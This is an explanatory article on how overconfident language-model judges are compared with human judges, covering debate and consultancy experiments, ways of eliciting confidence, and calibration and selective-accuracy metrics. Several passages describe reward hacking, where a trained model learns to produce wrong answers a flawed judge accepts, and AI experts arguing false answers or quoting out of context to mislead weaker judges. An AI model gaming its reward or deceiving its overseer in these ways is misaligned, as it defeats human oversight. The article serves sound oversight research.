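# Overconfidence of language-model judges: calibration and selective accuracy compared with human judges

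## What is a language-model judge, and when is it overconfident?

A language-model judge is a language model that reads an answer, or a set of arguments about an answer, and gives a verdict on which answer is right or better. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge". They had strong models such as GPT-4 compare chatbots' replies to open-ended questions, and the verdicts agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. They also examined some of the judges' faults, including biases toward longer replies and toward replies in a particular position. Overconfidence is a different kind of fault because it concerns the probability that a judge attaches to its verdict, and a judge can be overconfident even when most of its verdicts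 are good.

Most model judges score outputs. Human raters can apply subtle criteria, but they are slow and expensive. Older automatic metrics mostly count the words an answer shares with a reference text, which helps little when many different answers would be acceptable. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, describe model judges as the default way to evaluate open-ended output. In healthcare, 37 of the 49 studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) used a model judge purely to score or compare outputs, and only three used one to train a model.

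A judge's mistakes do the most damage during training. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model produces answers, a judge scores them, and training shifts the model toward whatever scored well. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this on mathematics problems, with a judge weaker than the model being trained. They sampled the judge eight times on each solution and used the share of favourable votes as the reward, so six votes out of eight earned 0.75. If such a judge consistently accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the model learns to produce it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out that accepting a wrong solution reinforces flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

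Researchers also use model judges in place of people in experiments on supervision. They worry that AI systems will come to know more than the people who check their work, so they test whether a supervisor who knows less can still get the right answer out of a system that knows more. Trials with people take weeks, so Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker language models as the supervisors. If people and models reach similar verdicts but differ in how sure they are, a protocol that relies on the judge's confidence may work with one and fail with the other.

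### Confidence and calibration

Unlike a bare verdict, a verdict with a probability helps the user decide whether to check it. In the scheme that Li and colleagues test, a cheap judge goes first. Its verdict stands if the probability is high enough; otherwise the question goes to a stronger, more expensive judge. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the same arrangement with a person as the second reader. In both cases, the saving depends on the confident verdicts being mostly right. If the judge is as likely to give 95% to a mistake as to a correct verdict, those mistakes are accepted without a second review.

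A judge's probabilities can also affect training directly. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, combine the marks of two judges, each of which spreads its probability over the marks 1 to 5. Each judge's weight is 1/(1 + variance), so a judge that concentrates its probability on a single mark counts for more. Suppose one judge puts all its probability on 5 and the other splits it evenly between 2 and 4. The first has variance 0 and weight 1, while the second has an expected mark of 3, variance 1 and weight ½. The combined mark is (5 + ½ × 3)/1.5, or about 4.3, whereas a plain average would be 4. The first judge's certainty therefore raises the reward, even if that certainty is unjustified.

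Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a judge assigns a probability of 70% to A and 30% to B. Its verdict is A, and its **confidence** is 70%, the probability it assigns to that verdict being right. On a two-answer question, confidence cannot fall below 50%, because the judge would then have picked the other answer.

**Calibration** is agreement between a judge's confidence and its accuracy over many verdicts. When a calibrated judge gives verdicts at 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. A judge is **overconfident** when its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and **underconfident** when it is lower. For example, if a judge gives ten verdicts at 90% confidence and seven are right, its accuracy is 70% and it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If it had given the same ten verdicts at 60% confidence, it would have been underconfident by 10 points.

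Ten verdicts are weak evidence of overconfidence, though. A perfectly calibrated judge giving ten independent verdicts at 90% confidence would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time by bad luck. If a judge gets only 70 of 100 such verdicts right, bad luck is not a plausible explanation. Claims about calibration therefore need many verdicts at each level of confidence, and a single wrong verdict cannot show that a judge is overconfident, however certain the judge was.

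A judge can be overconfident in some of its verdicts even when its average confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts at 60% confidence, of which 70 are right, and another 100 at 95%, of which 85 are right. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 77.5%, but it is underconfident on the first hundred and overconfident on the second. Someone who acts only on the 95% verdicts will encounter 15 errors, three times the 5 expected at that confidence. "Overconfident" can therefore describe all of a judge's verdicts together or only those within some range of confidence. A calibration curve shows the difference by plotting accuracy against confidence for each range.

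Calibration and accuracy are different properties, and a judge can have either without the other. A judge that gets 90 out of 100 questions right but reports 100% confidence every time is accurate but badly calibrated, while one that gets 55 right and reports 55% every time is perfectly calibrated but barely better than a coin flip. Even a well-calibrated judge's confidences may not help separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones. If a judge is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every verdict, its confidences don't show which verdicts are more likely to be wrong. An overconfident judge may still report higher confidence in the verdicts that are more likely to be right. Discarding its less confident verdicts then raises accuracy on the rest, even though every confidence is too high.

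All of these describe a judge on a particular set of questions. Li and colleagues write that calibration depends on the model, the task and how one asks for the probability. A judge that is well calibrated on easy questions may be poorly calibrated on hard ones, so a fair comparison between people and a model needs the same questions and, ideally, the same evidence.

### The hidden story

The most direct comparison of human and model judges' confidence is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), a study of debate between AI systems. It found that people who judged the debates were underconfident, while GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, was consistently overconfident on the same transcripts.

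Their design needed experts who could know the answer and a judge who could not, so they hid a text from the judge, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had done in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The experts could read a long story. The judge saw a question about it and two possible answers, one of them right, and had to choose using only what the experts wrote.

The questions come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading-comprehension dataset built to test whether models can understand long documents. Hired writers, mostly with a background in literature or teaching, read a whole text and wrote ten questions on it, each with four options. One of the easier questions is about a character's greatest fear, and the options are being disappointed, losing his mind, being lost and alone, and living forever. The answer is being lost and alone, which someone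 who hasn't read the story could only guess.

Two groups of readers then checked each question. Five people had 40 seconds to skim or search the text, and then 5 more seconds to answer without it. Three or five others read the text with no time limit. Questions that most of the timed readers got wrong went into the HARD subset, which holds 3,360 of the 6,737 questions that passed the checks. The untimed readers also said whether each question had a single clear answer and which wrong option was the most tempting, or the best "distractor".

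Khan and colleagues were stricter still. They kept a question only if every unhurried reader had chosen the right answer and had called the question answerable and unambiguous, and if fewer than half of the hurried readers had got it right. This matters for calibration because an ambiguous question would make a confident judge look wrong when the answer key was at fault. They then cut the four options to two, the right answer and the best distractor. A tempting distractor gives the expert defending it a plausible case to argue. Without one, the models of the time would often concede when told to defend a false answer, which would reveal the right answer to the judge.

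Both studies used only science-fiction stories, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, so that general knowledge would not help the judges. This seems to have worked. In Michael and colleagues' debates, the judges' probabilities before any argument were between 45% and 55% in 91% of cases. Nearly all of a judge's final confidence must therefore come from the transcript.

Hiding the story from the judge is convenient for studying confidence, but it is also an unusual situation. Kenton and colleagues (2024) called this limit on the judge artificial, since future systems will probably surpass their supervisors in reasoning and other skills, not only in what they have read. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) hide no text in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They have a strong model argue about little-known scientific developments in front of laypeople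 and weaker models. But when the story is hidden, the judge cannot ignore the arguments and rely on prior knowledge, which is partly why Khan and colleagues chose that design.

Khan and colleagues used a quotation tool to help protect judges who cannot see the story from experts who make things up. An expert puts quotation tags around words from the story, and a program looks for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitals. It labels the quotation as verified if it finds a match and unverified if it doesn't. Judges are told to trust only verified quotations. The check establishes only that the words are in the story, so an expert can still quote a real line out of context or leave out the line next to it that settles the question.

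### Debate and consultancy

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (*AI safety via debate*, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue in short statements before a human judge, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that a system arguing a false case would lose to an opponent who could expose it.

In the version that Khan and colleagues ran, **debate** lasts three rounds. Two copies of a model receive opposite answers to defend, under nearly identical instructions. In each round both write at the same time, up to 150 words, having seen only the earlier rounds. In the main human trial each expert produced sixteen drafts of every argument, and GPT-4-Turbo, acting as a mock judge without the story, picked the most persuasive. (So GPT-4-Turbo later judged arguments that GPT-4-Turbo had already selected for being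 convincing, a point worth remembering when its confidence comes up.)

In **consultancy**, one expert, the consultant, argues without an opponent for a single assigned answer over three rounds while a judge asks questions. The limit rises to 300 words per argument so that experts write at most 900 words in total under both protocols, and a difference between the protocols cannot come from length.

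The consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues, who devised the procedure, gave two reasons. The first is that it makes consultancy comparable to debate. A debate always has one expert on each side, so the judge starts with no reason to favour either answer, and assigning consultants equally to right and wrong answers recreates that starting point. The second is that developers train chatbots by rewarding answers that human raters like. If the raters cannot tell true from false, such training favours answers that merely sound true. Consultancy is meant as a worst case of this, with a single fluent expert who may be wrong and a judge who cannot check.

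The even split also makes consultancy a severe test of calibration, because the fact that a consultant defends an answer is no evidence for that answer. A judge who always sides with the consultant will be right 50% of the time, so a judge who does this and reports 90% confidence each time is overconfident by 40 percentage points. If consultants were right in 80% of cases, the same judge would be overconfident by only 10 points.

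Elasky and colleagues object that consultancy can be an unfairly weak baseline when the consultant must defend an answer it would not endorse. They prefer "open" consultancy, in which the expert argues for the answer it reached itself. Their objection mainly concerns claims that debate beats consultancy, but it also applies to calibration. How overconfident a judge looks in consultancy depends partly on the experimenters' choice to assign the consultant the wrong answer 50% of the time, so the same overconfidence should not be assumed with an adviser who is usually right.

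The last distinction concerns who talks to the experts. In a **static** protocol the final judge only reads a finished transcript. In an **interactive** protocol a judge writes messages during the session, for instance to ask for clarification or to press one side on a weak point, and everyone sees them. Consultancy needs somebody to ask the questions, so in the static version Khan and colleagues gave that job to GPT-4-Turbo and had a person read the result. Their human trials thus had four arms:

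| Protocol | Experts | Who writes to the experts | Who gives the final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static debate | Two | Nobody | A person |
| Static consultancy | One | GPT-4-Turbo | A person |
| Interactive debate | Two | The same person who decides | A person |
| Interactive consultancy | One | The same person who decides | A person |

As the final judge, GPT-4-Turbo read the transcripts from all four arms. In the interactive sessions, someone else had questioned the experts, and the transcripts still showed that person's doubts and leanings.

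## How is a confidence obtained from a model judge and from a human judge?

Khan and colleagues calculated GPT-4-Turbo's confidence in its verdicts on those transcripts from the probabilities it gave to the letters A and B, rather than prompting it to state a number. The human judges entered their confidence as a number themselves. The choice of method can change how well calibrated a judge looks even if its verdicts stay the same.

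### Token probabilities

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each token it computes a probability for every token it could write next. If the prompt tells a judge to reply with only A or B, the probabilities of those two tokens show how strongly the model leans toward each answer. They rarely add up to exactly 1, because a little probability goes to other tokens, so researchers rescale them. Model interfaces usually return natural logarithms of the probabilities, or log-probabilities. If a and b are the log-probabilities of the two letters, the softmax formula gives:

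confidence in A = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Suppose the model judge gives A a probability of 0.90 and B a probability of 0.05, with the remaining 0.05 on other tokens. The confidence in A is 0.90/(0.90 + 0.05), or 94.7%. The log-probabilities of A and B are −0.105 and −2.996, and the confidence depends only on the difference between them. A difference of 2.2 gives 90%, 4.6 gives 99%, and 6.9 gives 99.9%.

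Khan and colleagues used the same prompt to select persuasive drafts and to measure the judge's confidence. For two drafts defending the same answer, GPT-4-Turbo gave that answer log-probabilities of −0.00015 and −0.048, or about 99.98% and 95%. High confidence was expected because a placeholder sentence stood in for the opponent's argument, but the example shows that this method can produce values very close to 100%.

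Studies also use "token probability" for other calculations. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews one study that applies the softmax to the answer letters, another that shows the model a proposed answer and reads off the probability of the token "True", and a third that averages over every token in the response. The third method partly measures how predictable the wording is, so a fluent explanation of a wrong answer could score well.

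Writing out reasoning before the answer pushes the final token probability toward 100%. The reasoning may already have concluded that A is right, which makes the letter A the obvious next token, so its probability no longer reflects any uncertainty before the reasoning. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured this on GPT-4o by the spread of its probabilities over the possible verdicts, where 0 means that all the probability is on one verdict. When GPT-4o judged which of two replies was better, the average spread was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with a brief explanation first.

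The effect can make the number useless. In *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini checked claims against a source, writing an analysis before its yes or no. The probability of the final token was above 0.999 in at least 99.4% of cases on each of three datasets. On two of them it separated right verdicts from wrong ones about as well as chance, and on the third it did worse than chance. *VERDI* instead estimates confidence from the analysis, for instance by checking whether the intermediate conclusions agree with the verdict and whether the quotations exist in the source. This worked better on all three datasets, but it needs labelled examples to learn how to weight each check.

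Leaving out the reasoning can make a judge much less accurate. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose between replies slightly better without it on one of two benchmarks, but Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained for judging, fell from 75% accuracy to 33% on the other. GPT-4-Turbo in the debate study had to output a single letter with no reasoning first, so reasoning cannot explain its overconfidence there.

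### Asking for a number

The simplest alternative is to ask the judge to write down the probability that its verdict is right. This works with any model that returns text, which matters because token probabilities are increasingly hard to get. Qi and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, Anthropic provided none for its Claude models and OpenAI hid them for its reasoning models when reasoning was on.

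Stated confidences tend to be high, round numbers. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work by Xiong and colleagues in which most of them fell between 80% and 100% and were multiples of 5. Quality scores also cluster on a few values. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored chatbot replies from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and two replies to the same prompt tied about two-thirds of the time. If a judge gives 90% confidence to half of its verdicts, no threshold can separate the better of those verdicts from the worse ones.

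A model judge's stated confidence may be more than a rounded token probability. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes the simplest account, in which the model just reads out the signal that determined its answer. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites evidence that the number can also reflect a further internal assessment of the answer's quality. Whatever the mechanism, stated confidence and token probabilities often give different estimates of how well calibrated a model is.

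Neither stated confidence nor token probabilities are consistently better calibrated. Landesberg asked for the probability that one reply was better than another and found an average calibration error of 0.12, against 0.27 for token probabilities. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found the reverse when seven models answered multiple-choice questions in African languages. The expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, was 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for token probabilities. In English the two were about equal. A claim that a model is overconfident should therefore specify which kind of confidence was tested, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) asks evaluators to do.

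### Asking more than once

A third method is to run the judge several times on the same question, with some randomness in its output, and take the share of runs that agree as the confidence. If eight runs out of ten choose A, the confidence is 80%. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, tried between 5 and 30 runs and settled on 10.

With so few runs the number is coarse and noisy. A judge that picks A 90% of the time will pick it in all ten runs about 35% of the time, and its confidence will then come out as 100%. The larger problem is that agreement measures how stable a verdict is. A judge that falls for the same misleading quotation in every run gets 100% for a mistake. In Radharapu and colleagues' tests, sampling gave an ECE of 0.07 with a Qwen model on human preferences, where stated confidence gave 0.19. With a Llama model on questions that have an objectively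 right answer, sampling did worse, at 0.20 against 0.13. (They also trained probes that estimate confidence from a model's internal activations.)

Simulated annotators vary the prompt instead. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, devised the method for a system that refers doubtful cases to stronger judges. They collect a few preferences from each of several people and put one person's choices into the prompt as examples. The judge then gives token probabilities for the new case. They repeat this for each person, average the probabilities, and take the answer with the highest average:

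confidence = the largest value, over the answers y, of (p₁(y) + … + p_N(y))/N

Here N is the number of simulated people, and p₁(y) is the probability of answer y when the prompt contains the first person's examples. If five people give probabilities for A of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.30, the confidence in A is their mean, 0.68. For GPT-4-Turbo on a set of chatbot replies, this method had an ECE of 0.095, compared with 0.217 for ordinary token probabilities and 0.215 for stated confidence.

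The name is probably an overstatement, though. When Jung and colleagues assigned the preferences in the examples at random, ECE was still only 0.113, so about 85% of the improvement remained without any real person's preferences. Most of the benefit seems to come from averaging over different prompts. They also measured accuracy as agreement with the majority of human raters, which is not the same as being right about a story.

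To account for position bias, researchers present the same case twice with the answers swapped. Khan and colleagues expected GPT-4-Turbo's confidence to be near 50% when the swap changed its verdict. Its confidence was lower on average in these cases, but in 25% of them it stayed above 98%. If a judge gives an answer 98% in one order and 2% in the other, the average is 50%, which reflects the judge's uncertainty much better than either number alone.

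Averaging the probabilities from the two orders is better than averaging the verdicts. If a judge gives one answer a 95% chance of being better in one order and 45% in the other, the verdicts cancel out, but the average probability is 70%, which still favours that answer. Averaging cannot remove an error that occurs in both orders, such as trusting a quotation taken out of context.

The methods differ in what they need and what they cost:

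| Method | Access needed | Cost per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Log-probabilities of the answer tokens | One call, with one output token if there is no reasoning |
| Stated confidence | Text output | One call and a few extra tokens |
| Repeated sampling | Text output that varies between runs | About ten calls |
| Simulated annotators | Log-probabilities and examples of human preferences | About five calls with longer prompts |
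| Both answer orders | Same as the method it is combined with | Double |

### Words, abstention and numbers

The format of the reply can matter a great deal, even for one model and one set of questions. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B short logic puzzles. For example, a stamp is in a yellow, white or black case. If the puzzle rules out white and black, the stamp must be in the yellow case, but if it rules out only black, the stamp could be in either the yellow or the white case. The set had 150 puzzles whose answer was certain and 300 whose answer was not.

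The model could express uncertainty in words such as "might", by abstaining with "I don't know", or with a score from 1 (uncertain) to 5 (certain). On the uncertain puzzles, it wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it used words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it gave scores.

The 14% is 33 errors in 239 replies. It excludes 61 replies that listed all the possibilities or repeated the constraints, and over all 300 puzzles the rate would be 11%. The 80% counts only a score of 5 as certain, which is lenient because counting a 4 as certain could only have added errors. But the numeric prompt asked the model to rate its confidence in an answer it had not written, so a 5 might sometimes have meant that the model was sure nobody could tell where the stamp was.

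Mazzaccara and colleagues also searched the model for features (patterns of internal activity) associated with expressions of uncertainty. Strengthening 20 of them corrected about 94% of the errors in words and 30 of the 82 abstention errors, but only 1 of the 241 errors with scores. In this model, then, the features that affected the wording had almost no effect on the scores.

The experiment is too narrow to apply the 80% to model judges in general. Qwen3-4B is a small model, and the experiment switched off its reasoning mode; other research suggests that reasoning can reduce overconfidence. The puzzles also had no arguments to weigh. The result is better evidence that the format matters than of how overconfident a typical judge is.

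### Getting honest numbers from people

People can enter a probability in a form or set it with a slider, but they need a reason to enter what they believe. One obvious scheme, paying a judge a dollar multiplied by the probability they gave to the right answer, rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes A is 70% likely expects 58 cents from entering 70% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) and 70 cents from entering 100%.

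A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to someone who reports their actual belief. Michael and colleagues used a logarithmic rule, in which the score is log₂ of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round the judge requested. The table leaves out the charge for rounds and shows what a judge who believes A is 70% likely can expect:

| Probability entered for A | Score if A is right | Score if B is right | Expected score |
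|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 70% | −0.51 | −1.74 | −0.88 |
| 90% | −0.15 | −3.32 | −1.10 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −6.64 | −2.00 |

A judge that raises its probability for A from 70% to 99% gains half a point if A is right and loses almost five if A is wrong. If the judge believes A is right with probability q and enters p, its expected score is q log₂ p + (1 − q) log₂(1 − p), which is highest when p = q, for any q. The penalty for extra rounds does not change this, because it is the same whatever probability the judge enters.

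Michael and colleagues paid judges by the hour, regardless of score, and ranked them by average score. The interface used bars to show the score the judge would get if each answer were right. Ranking is a slightly weaker incentive than payment by score, since a judge who cares only about finishing first may take a gamble that lowers their expected average. This should matter less over many debates.

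A proper rule also has to make sense to the people it is meant to motivate. Khan and colleagues first showed their judges a score based on a quadratic rule, a proper rule that penalises squared error. Many judges concluded that they should always enter the maximum. The researchers then dropped the score, told the judges to aim for good calibration, and paid them their normal rate of $35 an hour to practise giving probabilities in a calibration training game for one to two hours.

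### Two traps in comparing people with models

Khan and colleagues' human judges entered probabilities in steps of 5 points, up to 95%. GPT-4-Turbo's token probabilities had no such limit. Suppose a person and a model are both right in 97% of the verdicts they are most confident in. The person, at 95%, looks underconfident by 2 points, while the model, at 99.9%, looks overconfident by almost 3. The limit can also hide human overconfidence, because someone who would have entered 100% can enter only 95%.

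Stopping the human scale at 95% can change a recorded confidence by at most 5 points, so it cannot explain a gap of 15 or 20 points. An easy check is to lower every model confidence above 95% to 95% and see whether the gap remains. The human scale also had no 50% option, so a judge who had no idea which answer was right had to enter at least 55% for one of them.

The second mistake, which can be more serious, is to read a confidence rating as a probability. Some scales let people choose one of two answers and then rate their confidence from 0 to 100. If someone chooses A and enters 30, that cannot be their probability that A is right, because a probability below 50% would favor B. They probably mean that they are not very sure.

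Suppose people choose between two answers and rate their confidence at 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. They do this for 100 verdicts, and 55 are right. If the rating means a 30% probability of being right, they are underconfident by 25 points. If 0 means a pure guess and 100 means certainty, a rating of 30 corresponds to 65%, and they are overconfident by 10 points. The ratings can't be used to measure calibration unless it is clear which meaning people had in mind, though they may still show which verdicts are more likely to be right. Asking for a probability for each answer, with the two adding up to 100%, avoids the problem, as does a scale that starts at 50%. The same ambiguity can arise when a model judge has to fill in a "confidence" field from 0 to 100.

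## How are the calibration curve and the selective-accuracy curve drawn and read?

Both curves require a confidence for each verdict and an answer key that shows which verdicts are right. A calibration curve compares confidence with accuracy. A selective-accuracy curve shows how accuracy changes when a user drops the least confident verdicts. A judge can do well on one curve and badly on the other.

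An invented example illustrates both curves. A model and a person each judge the same 100 two-answer questions, and each uses only four levels of confidence, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Judge | Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 99% | 60 | 48 | 80% | +19 points |
| Model | 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% | +20 points |
| Model | 75% | 10 | 6 | 60% | +15 points |
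| Model | 60% | 10 | 5 | 50% | +10 points |
| Human | 95% | 30 | 29 | 97% | −2 points |
| Human | 85% | 30 | 28 | 93% | −8 points |
| Human | 70% | 20 | 17 | 85% | −15 points |
| Human | 55% | 20 | 12 | 60% | −5 points |

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 68% of the questions, and 79% of those answers were correct.

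### Drawing the calibration curve

The curves show confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Each row of the table gives one point, and a line joins each judge's points. A perfectly calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal. The model is overconfident at every level because its four points all lie below the diagonal, while the human's points all lie above it.

The slope also shows whether accuracy increases with confidence. The model's accuracy rises from 50% to 80% as its confidence rises from 60% to 99%, so its more confident verdicts are more often correct, though accuracy stays well below stated confidence. A flat line would mean that confidence had no bearing on accuracy.

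What the curve leaves out is how many verdicts each point stands for. Sixty of the model's 100 verdicts sit in a single point, and a reader who gives the four points equal attention will misjudge the whole. The usual remedy is a small histogram of the confidences under the plot, as Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, describe for weather forecasts. (Forecasters call the calibration curve a reliability diagram.)

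Some plots use the probability that the judge gave to a fixed answer, say A, instead of its confidence in its own verdict, so the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 100%. The model's 99% verdicts then split into cases where it gave A 99% and cases where it gave A 1%. If the model is equally accurate in both, A is right in 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. An overconfident judge's curve is therefore flatter than the diagonal, below it on the right and above it on the left. This means that on the left half of the plot, a curve above the diagonal shows overconfidence, not underconfidence.

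### Mean gap, ECE and Brier score

The simplest summary is the **mean gap**, average confidence minus accuracy. It is positive when a judge is overconfident on average and negative when underconfident. The model's gap is 0.909 − 0.73 = +0.179, and the human's is 0.79 − 0.86 = −0.07.

ECE, the average gap over groups of verdicts, ignores the sign of each gap and weights it by the group's share of the verdicts:

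ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of verdicts in group g and N is the total. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.19 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.179 for the model and 0.07 for the human.

ECE and the size of the mean gap agree here only because each judge errs in one direction throughout. When a judge is underconfident in some groups and overconfident in others, the errors cancel in the mean gap but add up in ECE. The opening section's judge with 100 verdicts at 60% and 100 at 95% has a mean gap of zero and an ECE of 0.10. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), an audit of model judges, proves that calibration error can never be smaller than the mean gap. A large mean gap therefore proves miscalibration, but a judge with a mean gap of zero may still be miscalibrated. ECE has no sign, so an ECE of 0.07 could belong to an overconfident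 judge or an underconfident one.

The Brier score is the squared difference between confidence and outcome, averaged over all verdicts without grouping them. The outcome is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right verdict at 99% adds 0.0001 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.98. Lower scores are better, and the model scores 0.220 to the human's 0.109. The model's twelve wrong verdicts at 99% account for more than half of its total. Giving 50% to every verdict would score 0.25. If the model had given 73% to every verdict, it would have scored 0.197, which is better than its actual score.

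It is tempting to conclude from 0.220 and 0.109 that the human is better calibrated. That happens to be true, but the Brier scores don't establish it, because the score also depends on other things. A decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 separates them:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, Σ (n_g/N)(confidence_g − accuracy_g)². Despite the name, lower is better.
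- Resolution is how far the groups' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy, Σ (n_g/N)(accuracy_g − accuracy)². Higher is better, and a judge whose accuracy is the same at every confidence gets zero.
- Uncertainty is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which is largest for a judge who is right half the time.

| Judge | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.033 | 0.010 | 0.197 | 0.220 |
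| Human | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.120 | 0.109 |

The human's score is 0.109, although the rounded terms give 0.108. The two scores differ by 0.111, of which 0.077 comes from uncertainty, 0.026 from reliability and 0.008 from resolution. So about two-thirds of the human's advantage comes from being right more often.

In weather forecasting, the Brier score's uncertainty term depends on the weather and is the same for every forecaster. When the event is "this verdict is right", the judge's own accuracy determines the term. The Brier scores of two judges with different accuracies are therefore not directly comparable, even on identical questions.

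A judge can even have a much better (lower) Brier score than another judge despite much worse calibration. Suppose a third judge gives 80% to every verdict and is right in 95 out of 100. It is underconfident by 15 points, yet its Brier score is 0.07. A judge who gives 73% every time and is right 73% of the time is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.197. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-5.5, which answered all 108 diagnostic questions correctly with an average confidence of 79%. It was underconfident by 21 points, but its Brier score was 0.063.

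Researchers sometimes use the Brier score as if it measured calibration alone. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ranks 15 models by Brier score on 200 four-option questions and calls the model with the lowest score the best calibrated. One human tester, with 70.5% accuracy, scored 0.105, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with 82.7%, scored 0.103. If each had always given a confidence equal to their overall accuracy, the tester would have scored about 0.208 and Gemini about 0.143. So although their scores were nearly equal, the tester's confidences improved on this baseline by about 0.10 and Gemini's by about 0.04. One tester is too few to support a claim about people in general. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) notes that proper scoring rules such as the Brier score assess calibration and resolution together.

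### Drawing the selective-accuracy curve

The selective-accuracy curve plots accuracy against coverage. At each confidence threshold, coverage is the share of verdicts above the threshold, and accuracy is computed on those verdicts alone. Lowering the threshold step by step until every verdict is included traces the curve. Many papers instead plot the error rate, called "selective risk", which is 1 minus selective accuracy.

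| Coverage | Model, right among kept | Model, selective accuracy | Human, right among kept | Human, selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 73 of 100 | 73% | 86 of 100 | 86% |
| 90% | 68 of 90 | 76% | no such threshold | – |
| 80% | 62 of 80 | 78% | 74 of 80 | 93% |
| 60% | 48 of 60 | 80% | 57 of 60 | 95% |
| 30% | no such threshold | – | 29 of 30 | 97% |

Dropping the 40 least confident verdicts raises the model's accuracy from 73% to 80%, and the human's from 86% to 95%. A user who wants 95% accuracy can get it from the human by dropping 40% of the verdicts. The model's accuracy can't reach 95% at any coverage, because its 60 most confident verdicts all have the same confidence and no threshold can separate them.

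Selective accuracy is measured only on the verdicts that are kept. To show how many mistakes will get through, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose counting the verdicts that are both kept and wrong, as a share of all verdicts. At 60% coverage, this share is 12% for the model and 3% for the human, down from 27% and 14% at full coverage.

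Ties need an explicit rule. If an evaluator wants the model's accuracy at 30% coverage anyway, the honest procedure is to keep 30 of the 60 tied verdicts at random, and the expected accuracy is still 80%. A program that happened to list the right verdicts first within each tie would instead report 100% accuracy at 48% coverage. *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025) gives the formula for random selection. If b verdicts with E errors are already in, and the next j come at random from a tied block of m verdicts with e errors, the expected error rate is

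(E + j × e/m) / (b + j)

At 50% coverage, the 50 verdicts kept for the human include all 30 given at 95% confidence, which contain one error, and 20 from a block of 30 that contains two errors. The expected error rate is (1 + 20 × 2/30)/50 = 4.7%, so the selective accuracy is 95.3%.

The line between the points can also mislead. The curve is often summarized by the area under it, and by convention accuracy is 100% when nothing is kept. If straight lines join the model's points, its accuracy appears to rise from 80% at 60% coverage towards 100% at zero coverage, passing 90% at 30% coverage, although no threshold gives 90% accuracy. A stepped line keeps accuracy at the last level reached. The model's area is 0.85 with straight lines and 0.78 with steps. For the human, whose largest tie is half the size, the areas are 0.95 and 0.93.

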